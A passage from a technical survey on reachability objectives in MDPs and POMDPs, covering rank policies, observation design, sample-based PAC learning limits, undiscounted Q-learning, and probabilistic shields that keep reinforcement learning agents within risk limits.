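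Any ε up to about 0.0101 works. For a fixed ε, these equations are linear and easy to solve. But the search has to find the policy and its success probabilities together, so the equations multiply one unknown by another. ETR-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones, and algorithms can solve them with polynomial storage. Whether they are in NP is a major open question.

### Rank policies

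Limit-sure reachability is harder to check than almost-sure reachability because it may require a whole family of policies. Asadi and colleagues describe the whole family at once with a rank policy, which gives each action it uses a whole-number rank k and plays that action with probability proportional to εᵏ. In the wait-or-commit example, "wait" has rank 0 and "commit" has rank 1.

Some tasks need more ranks. Suppose the agent must wait until it reaches s₁, then unlock a door, then commit. Unlocking in s₀ is fatal, and so is committing before the door is unlocked. Once the door is unlocked, extra waiting or unlocking does no harm. If "unlock" and "commit" both have rank 1, the agent is equally likely to do either first in s₁, so it succeeds with probability at most ½. If "commit" has rank 2, "unlock" almost always comes first. With ε = 0.01, the success probability is about 0.48 under the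 first assignment and about 0.97 under the second. As ε shrinks, the success probability under the second assignment tends to 1.

Asadi and colleagues prove that if memoryless policies can bring the success probability arbitrarily close to 1, some rank policy can too, with ranks small enough to write down in polynomial space. For the proof, they first remove the observations by replacing each action a with one action per observation z, meaning "do a if the observation is z, and otherwise stay put". This does not change the best probability that memoryless policies can achieve or approach.

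To check a rank policy, an algorithm works out where the run goes when ε is very small. In the door example, the agent leaves s₀ by waiting, because that is the lowest-ranked way out. It then leaves s₁ by unlocking and the next state by committing. In larger models, a run may circle among several states many times before a rare action takes it elsewhere. The algorithm treats such states as a group and adds up ranks to find the most likely exits. A model with n states has at most 2n − 1 groups, counting each single state as a group, so the check takes polynomial time. The rank policy works exactly when, in the limit, the target is the only group that the run can reach and never leave.

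Asadi and colleagues leave a practical implementation to future work. They suggest translating the search into a form that existing solvers for NP-complete problems can handle, as Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies did for almost-sure reachability.

### Choosing what the agent observes

A designer can sometimes give an agent better sensors instead of more memory. Konsta and colleagues study a three-by-three grid with the goal in the bottom right corner. The agent starts at random in one of the other eight cells. If it saw its exact position, it would need 2.25 steps on average to reach the goal. Two sensors can match this if the designer places them in the two cells above the goal. The agent then moves down when a sensor detects it and moves right otherwise. If the sensors are in the middle and right cells of the top row, the best average is 2.75.

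The method behind this example works for any MDP. It starts with a positional policy that is optimal when the state is visible, and gives two states the same observation if the policy takes the same action in both. The agent can then follow the policy from the observation alone. If the policy uses only two actions, two observations are enough, however many states there are.

The number of observations matters less than which states they separate. In the five-cell line, the agent also had two observations, but they gave its distance from the middle, not which side it was on. If the two observations had been "left of the middle" and "right of the middle", a positional policy could have done as well as one based on the exact cell.

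If fewer observations are available than this method needs, the designer must choose the sensors and the policy together. Konsta and colleagues study whether the designer can keep the expected cost below a threshold with a given number of observations. This problem is undecidable for general policies, NP-complete for positional policies, and ETR-complete for randomised memoryless policies. Chatterjee, Chmelík and Ufuk Topcu (2018) had already shown that the corresponding problem for almost-sure reachability is NP-complete when the agent's memory is limited.

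For positional policies, the general-purpose solver Z3 found optimal observations for a line of 377 cells and a 24-by-24 grid in about 20 seconds each. A brute-force search with PRISM took over three minutes for a line of nine cells and ran out of time on anything larger. Z3 could be slower when the limit on the average number of steps was looser. On a seven-cell line, it took 0.08 seconds to find a solution with the optimal average of 2 steps, but 15 seconds when the limit was 4.5 and more than ten minutes when it was 4.75. Konsta and colleagues suspect that a looser limit enlarges the space the solver has to search.

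### Opponents with limited memory

Bose and colleagues also study games in which every player has partial information and a fixed number of memory values. For two players with opposed interests, an algorithm can decide with polynomial storage whether the agent has a policy that guarantees a given result. The agent may need to play some actions with extremely small probabilities, which would take exponentially many digits to write out. They store these probabilities in floating-point, as a few leading digits and an exponent, and show that the rounding changes the result only slightly.

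The guarantee holds only against opponents that stay within their memory limit. Suppose the agent repeatedly hides a coin in one hand and the opponent guesses which. If the agent alternates between left and right, a memoryless opponent that gets no information about earlier rounds guesses correctly half the time on average, but an opponent with one bit of memory can alternate too and guess correctly every time. Choosing a hand at random would protect the agent against both. In finite reachability games with simultaneous moves and a visible state, such as the snowball game, memoryless policies come arbitrarily close to the value, so the memory limit does no harm.

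### Learning small controllers

A finite-memory policy is also called a finite-state controller. In 1997 and 1998, Eric Hansen developed a method for improving such controllers step by step. *Learning Finite-State Controllers for Partially Observable Environments* instead uses the agent's experience to adjust a controller's probabilities by gradient descent. The method balanced a pole with only part of the information this task usually provides. It guarantees only a local optimum, so a better controller of the same size may exist.

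Current reinforcement learning methods often use a recurrent neural network, which summarises past observations in a vector of real numbers. This vector can take so many values that it is difficult to prove anything about the policy. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to extract finite automata from such networks. One approach groups similar vectors into clusters and treats each cluster as a memory value. Another tests the network on chosen inputs and corrects the automaton whenever its output differs from the network's. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws on this literature to apply deep reinforcement learning to finite-state controllers.

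If a model of the environment is available, an extracted controller is much easier to verify than the network. Pairing each state with each memory value gives a finite Markov chain, which is an MDP without choices. A POMDP with 1,000 states and a controller with ten memory values give at most 10,000 pairs, and solving a system of linear equations gives the exact probability of reaching the target. This guarantee holds only if the agent runs the controller itself, because the network may behave differently on histories that the extraction did not reproduce correctly.

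### Sufficient conditions

In a finite model, a memoryless policy does as well as any policy with memory in each of these cases:

1. The agent sees the state, and any opponent takes turns with it. A positional policy then attains the highest probability of reaching the target or of staying safe.
2. The agent sees the state, an opponent moves at the same time, and the agent only has to come close to the reachability value. The policy may have to randomise.
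3. The agent only has to reach the target with positive probability. Uniformly random actions are enough.
4. Some positional policy that is optimal for the visible state takes the same action in all states that look alike.
5. The observation includes the belief support, and the agent has to stay safe or reach the target with probability 1. For reachability, the policy may have to randomise.

For other POMDPs, a memoryless policy gives the following guarantees from a known starting state exactly when the stated condition holds:

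1. It stays safe with probability 1 if the designer can assign one action to each observation so that no bad state is reachable.
2. It reaches the target with probability 1 if the designer can assign a set of actions to each observation so that every state the agent can reach before the target still has a path to it. The path may use only the assigned actions.
3. Memoryless policies reach the target limit-surely if some rank policy's probability of success tends to 1 as ε tends to 0.

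## What can be learned about reachability from samples, 2014 to 2026

Attractors, value iteration and the algorithms on belief supports all require a model of the environment. A reinforcement learning agent usually starts without one. It knows the states and actions but not the transition probabilities, and it can only try actions, see where they lead and, in a simulator, go back to the start. If it sees the state, some positional policy attains the reachability value, so it doesn't need memory. But it has to find such a policy from a limited number of samples, each of which is one observed transition.

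The usual standard is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. The user picks an error ε and a failure probability δ. After N samples, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a policy whose success probability is within ε of the best. N may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, which the learner does not know. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted reward, but not for reachability.

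### A rare exit

Suppose a lever either never does anything or opens a door to the target with probability p at each pull. The reachability value is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, even if p is tiny, because the agent can keep pulling. With p = 10⁻⁶, the door stays shut through 100,000 pulls with probability (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000, or about 0.905, and the agent then sees exactly what it would see if the lever did nothing. More pulls would help, but for any number fixed in advance, p can be so small that the door will probably stay shut and the agent won't be able to tell the two cases apart.

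This agent cannot estimate the value, but it can still act well, because pulling the lever does no harm. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) rule this out by adding what amounts to a second lever. One lever leads to the target with probability p, the other leads to a dead end with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. A second MDP swaps the levers. The best policy in each MDP succeeds with probability 1, but any single policy's success probabilities in the two MDPs add up to 1, so no policy is within ε of the best in both if ε is below ½.

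Until the learner sees an exit, the two MDPs look identical, so in at least one of them its policy is bad with probability at least ½. It sees no exit in N samples with probability at least (1 − p)^N. To fail with probability at most δ in both MDPs, it therefore needs

$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For δ = 0.05, this is 22 samples if p is 0.1, 2,302 if p is 0.001, and about 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no N is large enough for every MDP of this size. The bound holds even if the learner can sample any action in any state without first reaching that state.

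Yang and colleagues also ran several existing learning algorithms on the two-lever task, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples the algorithms needed to find a good policy in 90% of runs rose steeply as p fell. A user who does not know p therefore cannot tell how many samples a given task will need.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, independently proved a similar result for safety. In their example, the agent can stay in one place or move permanently to another. One place is always safe, and the other leads to failure with a small probability at each step. The result also covers learners that keep revising their policy indefinitely, if the number of bad policies they output must stay below a bound known in advance. Alur and colleagues note that the proof can be adapted to reachability.

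Both examples work because a tiny change in a transition probability can completely change the reachability value. Raising the lever's exit probability from 0 to 10⁻⁶ raises the reachability value from 0 to 1, but raises the discounted value only from 0 to about 0.0001 when γ = 0.99. A learner of discounted reward can therefore ignore such a rare exit with little effect on its score.

### Objectives that escape

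Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for statements such as "eventually reach the target" and "always avoid the bad states". Yang and colleagues show that an LTL objective has a PAC guarantee exactly when some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run meets it. This condition holds for "reach the target within 100 steps" but not for "eventually reach the target".

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) gives a sufficient condition for PAC-learnability when an objective gives each run a numerical score. For every ε > 0, there must be a horizon H such that any two runs that agree for their first H steps have scores within ε of each other. The learner can then ignore everything after step H. Discounting supplies such a horizon, but undiscounted reachability has none, because two runs can agree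 for any number of steps even if only one of them ever reaches the target.

A designer can therefore obtain a PAC guarantee by adding a deadline or a discount factor, but the guarantee is for a different objective. With a deadline of 1,000 steps, a lever that works one time in a million has only about a 0.001 probability of opening the door. Learning methods that discount safety values also obtain a guarantee by changing the objective.

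### Assumptions that restore the guarantee

The two-lever argument fails if the learner knows a number p > 0 such that every possible transition has probability at least p. Tomáš Brázdil and colleagues used this assumption in 2014 to give a PAC algorithm for reachability, according to *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023). Under this assumption, if an action can lead out of a set of states, the probability that n tries all miss the exit is at most (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.01, a learner that sees no exit in 688 tries can conclude that there is none, with an error probability of at most 0.001.

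The learner must also estimate the transitions it does see. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from a 2019 paper by Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger. Suppose an action led to the target in 600 of 1,000 tries and to a dead end in the other 400. The method subtracts a statistical margin from both frequencies, which is 0.043 here if each estimate may be wrong with probability 0.05. This leaves 0.557 for the target and 0.357 for the dead end. The remaining 0.086 counts as failure in the lower bound and as success in the upper bound, so the value lies between 0.557 and 0.643. Interval iteration then propagates such bounds backward through the model. As with a known model, the bounds may not meet until the algorithm merges end components, which it recognises from samples using the minimum probability. If time runs out first, the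 2019 algorithm returns its current error bound, which Yang and colleagues point out can be as large as 1.

The guarantee depends on the assumed minimum probability. If a machine breaks with probability one in a million per action and the user has assumed a minimum of 0.01, the machine will probably get through 688 tries without breaking, and the learner will then classify it as unbreakable. Shields built from estimated probabilities have the same problem.

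Jie Fu and Ufuk Topcu (2014) instead assumed that the learner knows which transitions are possible. This solves the two-lever task without any samples, because the graph shows which lever leads to the target. Almost-sure reachability depends only on the graph, so the learner can also determine it without samples. But suppose each lever's rare exit can lead to either the target or the dead end, with a 90% chance of the target for one lever and 10% for the other. The graph then doesn't show which lever is better, and the learner still has to wait for exits to find out. Fu and Topcu's bound accordingly also depends on how long the MDP takes to settle into a steady state, which Yang and colleagues note is generally unknown.

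Perez and colleagues use a similar time, the ε-recurrence time T, as the only extra input. Under a fixed positional policy, a run eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves, and it keeps revisiting every state in that set. T is the number of steps a run needs, under the slowest positional policy, to visit every state of such a set twice with probability at least 1 − ε. In the two-lever task with p = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 0.05, T is about three million.

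Their algorithm counts how often it has tried each action in each state. Until it has tried an action k times, it assumes that the action leads to certain success. It computes the best policy for this optimistic model, follows it for T steps from the start, and updates the model. The optimism draws it towards actions it has not tried enough. It stops when its policy can no longer reach any of them within T steps. The final policy is then within 6ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the number of steps at which its current policy is more than 9ε below the best is at most

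$$\tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{|S|^3\,|A|\,T^3}{\varepsilon^4}\right),$$

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and Õ leaves out logarithmic factors. Doubling T multiplies the bound by eight.

The bound is polynomial but large. Perez and colleagues tested the algorithm on a gridworld with 12 states, four actions and T = 19, setting ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. With these values, their formula for k requires about 71 million tries of each action in each state to guarantee a policy within 0.3 of the best. The program took about 40 minutes. Every policy they observed was optimal, so a much smaller number of samples would probably have been enough. A user who knows only the minimum probability can bound T only very loosely. For 12 states and a minimum probability of 0.2, their formula gives about 2 × 10¹⁰ instead of 19.

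This algorithm covers all omega-regular objectives, including those written in LTL. Such objectives can require memory even when the agent sees the state. For example, an agent that must keep visiting two cells can store which one to visit next. The designer translates the objective into an automaton that tracks progress, and the agent uses the automaton's state as its memory. The objective fixes the size of this memory before learning begins, so greater precision requires more samples but no more memory.

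### Convergence without a sample bound

If the minimum probability is unknown, the learner can guess it and keep lowering the guess. The algorithm by Palasamudram and colleagues does this in stages. In stage k, it assumes the minimum is at least 2⁻ᵏ and collects enough samples that, if the assumption is true, its policy is within 2⁻ᵏ of the best with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. If the real minimum is one in a million, the assumption is true from stage 20 onwards.

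With probability 1, the learner eventually outputs only optimal policies. An MDP has only finitely many positional policies, so the highest success probability exceeds the next highest by some gap. Once the permitted error is below this gap, only an optimal policy qualifies. The failure probabilities of all stages have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. The learner cannot detect when its policies have become permanently optimal, so a user who stops it has no guarantee about the current policy.

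Earlier results were weaker. Alur and colleagues had left open whether any algorithm converges to the best success probability for every LTL objective. Le and colleagues (2024) found one that solves a sequence of discounted problems with the discount factor γ approaching 1. According to Palasamudram and colleagues, that method guarantees only that the policies' values converge, and a 2025 method by Majumdar and colleagues may output non-optimal policies infinitely often.

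The worst-case estimate of when only optimal policies remain is very pessimistic. For ten states, two actions and probabilities in whole tenths, the formula gives a gap of about 10⁻⁵⁸, and the permitted error first falls below that at stage 193. On nine standard benchmarks, the learned policies stopped improving at stage 2 in the median case. On one of them, a version of the dining philosophers problem, the bounds on the value began to converge only around stage 16. A good policy can appear long before the learner has evidence that it is good. However, at least one of the benchmarks is undemanding, because its best success probability is 0 and every policy is therefore optimal.

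All these methods store an estimate for every possible transition. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, avoid this by adapting Q-learning, which keeps one number Q(s, a) for each state and action. For 1,000 states and ten actions, that is 10,000 numbers instead of up to ten million. Their algorithm, Quasar, fixes the value at 1 in target states and 0 in dead ends. After action a leads from s to s′, it updates

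$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right],$$

where the step size α shrinks as the agent repeats the action. Ordinary Q-learning converges because discounting shrinks errors at each update. Quasar has no discounting, but if every policy eventually ends in a target or a dead end, the approaching end of the run has the same effect. Chang and Bansal prove that the estimates then converge to the true values with probability 1.

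This condition excludes end components outside the targets and dead ends. The state with the actions "try" and "wait" from the discussion of value iteration, whose true value is ½, shows why it is needed. Suppose α is 1 the first time the agent uses each action, and the first try reaches the target. Then Q(try) becomes 1. If the agent starts again and waits, Q(wait) also becomes 1. It stays at 1 because waiting leads back to the same state, whose best estimate is Q(wait) itself. Q(try) tends to 1/3 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3, which is below Q(wait), so the learned policy waits forever.

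Chang and Bansal point out that merging end components brings any MDP into the required form. But a learner that does not know the graph must first find the end components, which again requires knowing how rare an exit can be. The two-lever task needs no merging, since both levers eventually lead out. Quasar converges on it, but its convergence time grows without limit as p shrinks.

On standard benchmarks, a version that applies each episode's updates in reverse order found the best value with orders of magnitude fewer samples than the earlier model-based method. Quasar stops when no estimate changes by more than a chosen amount during an episode. This rule resembles the unsound stopping rule for value iteration and gives no bound on the remaining error.

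### What reward schemes promise

Most practical methods turn the objective into rewards and run a standard learning algorithm. The simplest scheme gives a discounted reward of 1 for reaching the target, which can favour a quick but unreliable policy unless the discount factor γ is close enough to 1. A learner that does not know the transition probabilities cannot tell how close γ must be. Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward, even one that depends on the whole history, ranks an optimal policy first for all transition probabilities.

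Long-run average reward avoids this problem because it can represent reachability exactly. But translating reachability into average reward does not make learning easier, and Alur and colleagues conclude that average reward has no PAC guarantee either.

Hahn and colleagues (2019) use reachability to learn objectives such as visiting a target infinitely often. In their modified task, each visit ends the run in success with probability 1 − λ. Suppose one policy gives exactly ten visits, and another gives infinitely many with probability ½ and otherwise none. The first policy fails the original objective, but at λ = 0.9 it succeeds in the modified task with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. The second succeeds with probability ½, so the learner prefers the first. At λ = 0.99, the first policy's probability of success falls to about 0.10, and the learner prefers the second. Policies are ranked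 correctly for every λ close enough to 1, but how close depends on the unknown transition probabilities, and in practice people pick a large default.

A scheme by Bozkurt and colleagues (2020) uses two discount factors and has the same kind of threshold. In 2023, Yang and colleagues proved that the scheme's discounted objective has a PAC guarantee when the discount factors are fixed. A learner can therefore get provably close to the best discounted score, but nobody can certify that the policy with the best score is also the one most likely to meet the original objective.

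### Learning with a hidden state

If the agent cannot see the state, then even when the minimum probability is known, no algorithm can learn a near-optimal finite-memory policy for every POMDP from a number of samples computed from that probability and the size of the model. If such an algorithm existed, anyone with an exact model could run it on simulated samples and calculate the success probability of the resulting policy. Going through all possible sequences of samples would remove the randomness. This procedure would approximate the reachability value of every POMDP, which Condon and Lipton's result rules out.

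A deadline makes learning possible again, because the agent can treat its whole history as a visible state. But the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. With two actions and two observations, there are about 10¹² histories of 20 steps.

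## Shields that restrict a learning agent, 2018 to 2026

A reinforcement learning agent finds out what an action does by trying it, which is a problem if the action is dangerous. Mohammed Alshiekh, Roderick Bloem and colleagues addressed this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017, presented at AAAI 2018). They compute the safe set before learning begins. The agent then learns as usual, but a shield blocks every action that could lead out of the set.

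### Building a shield

The designer supplies a safety specification in temporal logic and an abstraction of the environment, which is a model that keeps only what matters for safety. In the arcade game Pac-Man, the abstraction has to include the positions of the player and the ghosts, but not the coins. Each coin is either present or gone, so leaving out 50 coins makes the model smaller by a factor of up to 2⁵⁰. The construction then has four steps:

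1. Translate the specification into a finite automaton that detects violations. For "never open the valve twice in a row", the automaton stores whether the last action opened the valve.
2. Combine the automaton with the abstraction. The result is a safety game in which the agent picks an action and an opponent picks one of its possible outcomes.
3. Compute the safe set of this game by working backwards from the bad states.
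4. In each state of the safe set, allow the actions whose possible outcomes all lie in the safe set.

In the five-state game used earlier to explain attractors, with state 4 as the bad state, the safe set is {t, 1, 2, 3}. The shield blocks the moves from states 1 and 3 to state 4 and allows everything else.

This shield is memoryless, because the allowed actions depend only on the current state of the combined game. It is safe, because no allowed action leads out of the safe set and every state in the set has at least one allowed action. It also never interferes with a safe policy, a property that *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) calls maximal permissiveness. A blocked action can lead to a state from which the opponent can force a failure, so no safe policy would take it. In an MDP, the same shield is safe and maximally permissive if failure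 must have probability 0.

### Restricting or correcting the agent's choice

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses. A post-shield replaces the agent's chosen action if it isn't allowed. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) point out in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that a pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that can choose from a given list. A post-shield doesn't, but the designer has to choose the replacement, which could be the least risky action, the allowed action with the highest estimated reward, or a fixed action such as braking.

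The learning algorithm needs no changes to work with a post-shield because the shield has no memory. The shield's replacement action depends only on the state and the proposed action, so the environment and the shield together form another MDP with the same states. If the replacement also depended on memory hidden from the agent, an action's effects in a given state could depend on that memory too, and the agent would face a POMDP.

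Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on several learning tasks. The shielded agents performed at least as well as the unshielded ones on every task, and the shield improved learning on most. The main drawback was that someone had to supply a model of which actions are unsafe. Pranger and Könighofer write that shields are little used in practice because the tools that compute them do not connect easily to standard reinforcement learning software. Their library, TempestPy, provides this connection.

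### When some risk is acceptable

When outcomes are random, the classical shield blocks every action that could eventually lead to failure, however unlikely the failure. Heck and colleagues tested it in a five-by-three corridor with slippery cells and a pit. The shield allowed only 2% of the choices made by an agent trained to maximise reward without regard for safety.

Nils Jansen and colleagues proposed a less strict shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) and returned to it in an invited conference paper in 2020. This shield compares the risk of an action with the lowest risk achievable from the current state. Let V_min(s) be the lowest probability of failure that any policy can achieve from state s, and Q_min(s, a) the probability of failure if the agent takes action a and then acts as safely as possible. For a number δ between 0 and 1, the shield allows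 a if

$$\delta \cdot Q_{\min}(s,a) \le V_{\min}(s).$$

The shield allows only the safest actions at δ = 1, and actions with up to twice the lowest risk at δ = 0.5. Jansen and colleagues tried it on Pac-Man. The agent learned from three features, such as the distance to the nearest dot, while they computed the shield from a separate MDP of the safety-relevant events.

If the lowest risk is 0, any multiple of it is also 0, so the risk-ratio shield is as strict as the classical one. Heck and colleagues found this on all their benchmarks, so they also tested a variant that allows a fixed difference between an action's risk and the lowest risk. Pranger and Könighofer instead use a fixed threshold on the risk itself. For example, their shield can allow every action whose risk of failure within 15 steps is at most 0.05, and fall back to the least risky action if none qualifies.

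These shields judge one action at a time and assume that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards, so small risks can add up. In an example from Heck and colleagues, an agent passes through three states. In each of the first two, it can take a cautious action with no immediate risk or a risky action that fails with probability 0.1. The third state has only one action, which also fails with probability 0.1.

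| First action | Second action | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Cautious | 0.1 |
| Risky | Cautious | 0.19 |
| Cautious | Risky | 0.19 |
| Risky | Risky | 0.271 |

In both states, the risky action raises the lowest achievable risk from 0.1 to 0.19. Because this is less than double, a shield with δ = 0.5 allows both risky actions, and an agent that takes both fails with probability 0.271. Heck and colleagues introduce the example with a limit of 0.1, which even one risky action exceeds. The limit of 0.2 that they use later permits one risky action but not two.

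At this higher limit, whether a shield should allow a risky action in the second state depends on what the agent did in the first. A memoryless shield can be safe only by always blocking the risky action in one of the two states. One bit of memory is enough for deterministic policies. For randomised policies, the shield also has to record the probabilities with which the agent chose its actions, because a policy's probability of failure depends on the actions it could have taken as well as those it took.

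### Why no shield can be both safe and maximally permissive

Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP in which no shield, even one with unlimited memory, is both safe and maximally permissive.

For a limit of ½, their example amounts to a task in which a fair coin toss sends the agent to a left or a right room. Each room has a safe door and a fatal door.

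| Left room | Right room | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Safe door | Safe door | 0 |
| Fatal door | Safe door | ½ |
| Safe door | Fatal door | ½ |
| Fatal door | Fatal door | 1 |

A policy that takes the fatal door only in the left room stays within the limit, and so does one that takes it only in the right room. An agent that always takes the fatal door would fail with probability 1, so the shield has to block the fatal door in at least one room. It then interferes with the policy that takes the fatal door only in that room.

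The shield can tell these policies apart only with information about what the agent would have done in the other room. The history lacks this information because the agent never went there. The problem doesn't arise at a limit of 0, because a fatal door is then unacceptable in either room, whatever the agent does in the other.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

Since no shield can have both properties, Heck and colleagues define one shield for each. The optimistic shield calculates as if the agent would act as safely as possible everywhere outside the current run. It adds up the extra risk that the agent has taken:

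$$R = \sum_{k} \Pr(h_k)\,\bigl[Q_{\min}(s_k,a_k) - V_{\min}(s_k)\bigr],$$

where Pr(hₖ) is the probability of the run up to step k under the agent's choices. If the policy is randomised, Q_min is averaged over its action probabilities. The shield allows a choice as long as R does not exceed the limit minus the lowest achievable risk at the start.

In the example with three states and a limit of 0.2, the agent has a budget of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. A risky first action uses 0.09. The agent reaches the second state with probability 0.9, so another risky action there would use 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081. The total of 0.171 exceeds the budget, so the shield blocks the second risky action. This shield fails in the example with two rooms. Each room has probability ½, so each fatal door uses exactly the budget of ½, and the shield allows both.

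The pessimistic shield calculates as if the agent would act as dangerously as possible outside the current run. In the example with three states, the highest possible probability of failure is 0.271, so the agent first has to lower it by at least 0.071. A cautious first action lowers it by 0.081, to 0.19, and the shield then allows either action in the second state. A risky first action does not lower it, so the shield blocks that action. In the example with two rooms, the shield blocks both fatal doors.

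The optimistic shield allows every safe policy, but also some unsafe ones. The pessimistic shield makes every policy safe by interfering even with some that were already safe. Both shields depend on the history but need to store only running totals.

### Saturated shields

In the two-room example, the pessimistic shield is stricter than necessary. A shield could allow the fatal door on the left and block it on the right, and every policy would still fail with probability at most ½. Such a shield is saturated, meaning it is safe but would become unsafe if it allowed any further policy. The opposite shield, which allows the fatal door on the right and blocks it on the left, is also saturated. So is a shield that lets the agent take the fatal door with probability up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right, for any p between 0 and 1.

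Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general algorithm that computes one. Their program approaches one step by step, using a log of histories and the choice an agent made after each. It begins with a shield that allows only the safest actions. It then tentatively allows each choice in the log, computes the highest probability of failure among all policies that the shield would now allow, and keeps the change if this probability is within the limit. The resulting shield depends on the order of the log. If the log first lists the fatal door on the left, the program allows it and later rejects the one on the right.

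The program can also build the shield while the agent is running, but it must update the shield only between episodes. Suppose it updated the shield during an episode and the agent always chose the fatal door. Whichever room the agent entered, it would request that door first, and allowing the request would seem safe. The agent would then fail with probability 1.

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on four models, with three agents and three limits for each. The table shows the results for the agent that ignores safety, at a 20% limit. Each cell with two numbers gives the probability of failure, followed by the share of choices the shield allowed.

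| Model | No shield | Classical | Fixed difference in risk | Built from a log | Built from a log, memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 15 states | 12.5% | 0%; 2.0% | 12.5%; 73.5% | 12.5%; 96.8% | 12.5%; 73.5% |
| Power management, 797 states | 47.9% | 0%; 77.1% | 47.9%; 100% | 9.7%; 90.8% | 15.5%; 92.4% |
| Drone delivery, 1,859 states | 24.0% | 0%; 20.7% | 24.0%; 100% | 20.0%; 65.6% | 5.4%; 23.9% |
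| Drone delivery, about 87,000 states | 91.2% | 0%; 16.0% | 13.9%; 91.5% | 20.0%; 74.3% | 0%; 16.0% |

The shield based on a fixed difference in risk exceeded the limit on two of the four models. On the larger drone model, it was less restrictive than the shield built from a log and stayed within the limit, though without a guarantee in advance. In the corridor, the agent stayed within the limit without a shield, but the shield built from a log blocked 3.2% of its choices.

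Memory made a large difference on the drone models. On the power management model, the memoryless version allowed slightly more choices, probably because if a memoryless shield allows an action after one history, it allows that action after every history. Building the shield during operation reduced the share of allowed choices from 74.3% to 73.3% on the larger drone model and from 65.6% to 53.8% on the smaller one. Even the slowest shield processed about 700 choices per second, and none needed more than 500 MB of memory.

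### Declaring risks in advance

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, get around the problem of the two rooms by having the agent declare how much risk it will take in each possible next state. They add a risk budget q to the state. When the agent takes action a, it assigns a new budget q(s′) to every state s′ that might come next, and the shield enforces

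$$\sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,q(s') \le q \qquad\text{and}\qquad q(s') \ge \beta(s'),$$

where β(s′) is an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk from s′. The first condition keeps the average budget from growing. The second ensures that the agent can always stay within the budget it receives.

In the two-room example, an agent with an initial budget of ½ can assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, and then take the fatal door only on the left. It can also do the reverse, or assign ½ to each room and take the fatal door with probability ½ in either, but it can't assign 1 to both. Every policy within the limit is therefore available if the agent declares suitable budgets. This does not contradict the theorem by Heck and colleagues, because their shields must evaluate an action without a declaration about the other room.

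The agent can also use the remaining budget in place of the history. If β is exact, a policy that depends only on the current state and the remaining budget can achieve the highest reward possible within the limit. A policy that depends on the state alone may earn less, because the reward is discounted and the risk is not. However, the budget is a real number, so the agent may need infinitely many memory values to store it exactly.

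The method assumes that the designer knows all transition probabilities that matter for safety. Under this assumption, every policy the agent tries during training stays within the limit, starting with the first episode. The bound β has to come from a sound method such as interval iteration, because an underestimate could make the shield accept budgets that the agent cannot stay within.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield with PPO, a widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithm, in six environments with 81 to about 100,000 states and limits of 0.1% to 5% on the probability of failure. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training and clearly outperformed two methods that learn to respect the limit without a shield. It earned close to the maximum reward in all four gridworlds, although it learned much more slowly than unshielded PPO when it had to find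 a detour around lava.

### Shields from estimated probabilities

A program can estimate unknown transition probabilities from samples, but a shield that treats the estimates as exact may allow a dangerous action that has not yet led to a failure in those samples.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses probability intervals instead of single estimates. After ten tries without a failure, a 95% confidence interval for the probability of failure runs from 0 to about 0.31. After 1,000, it runs from 0 to about 0.004. The shield uses the same risk budgets as the 2025 method, but requires the budget condition to hold for the worst probabilities in the intervals, as if an opponent picked them after the agent chose its action.

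This method assumes that a simulator can sample every action in every safety-relevant state. Like the learning algorithms described earlier, it also needs either the graph of possible transitions or a minimum transition probability. In the experiments, every policy that the shield permits stays within the limit during and after training, with an overall confidence of at least 95%. The agent may fail while the simulator is collecting samples, so the guarantee begins only once the shield is in place.

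The experiments covered two variants each of a media streaming task, a gridworld with bombs and Pac-Man. Shields based on single estimates often exceeded the permitted failure rate at small and moderate sample sizes, while the robust shields stayed within it. The robust shields were conservative when data were scarce, but rewards approached those obtained with known probabilities as the number of samples grew. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, small samples gave intervals so wide that no shield could meet the limit. The proof is stronger evidence of safety than the measured failure rates, which are rough because each evaluation had only 15 episodes and a single failure changes the rate by almost seven percentage points.

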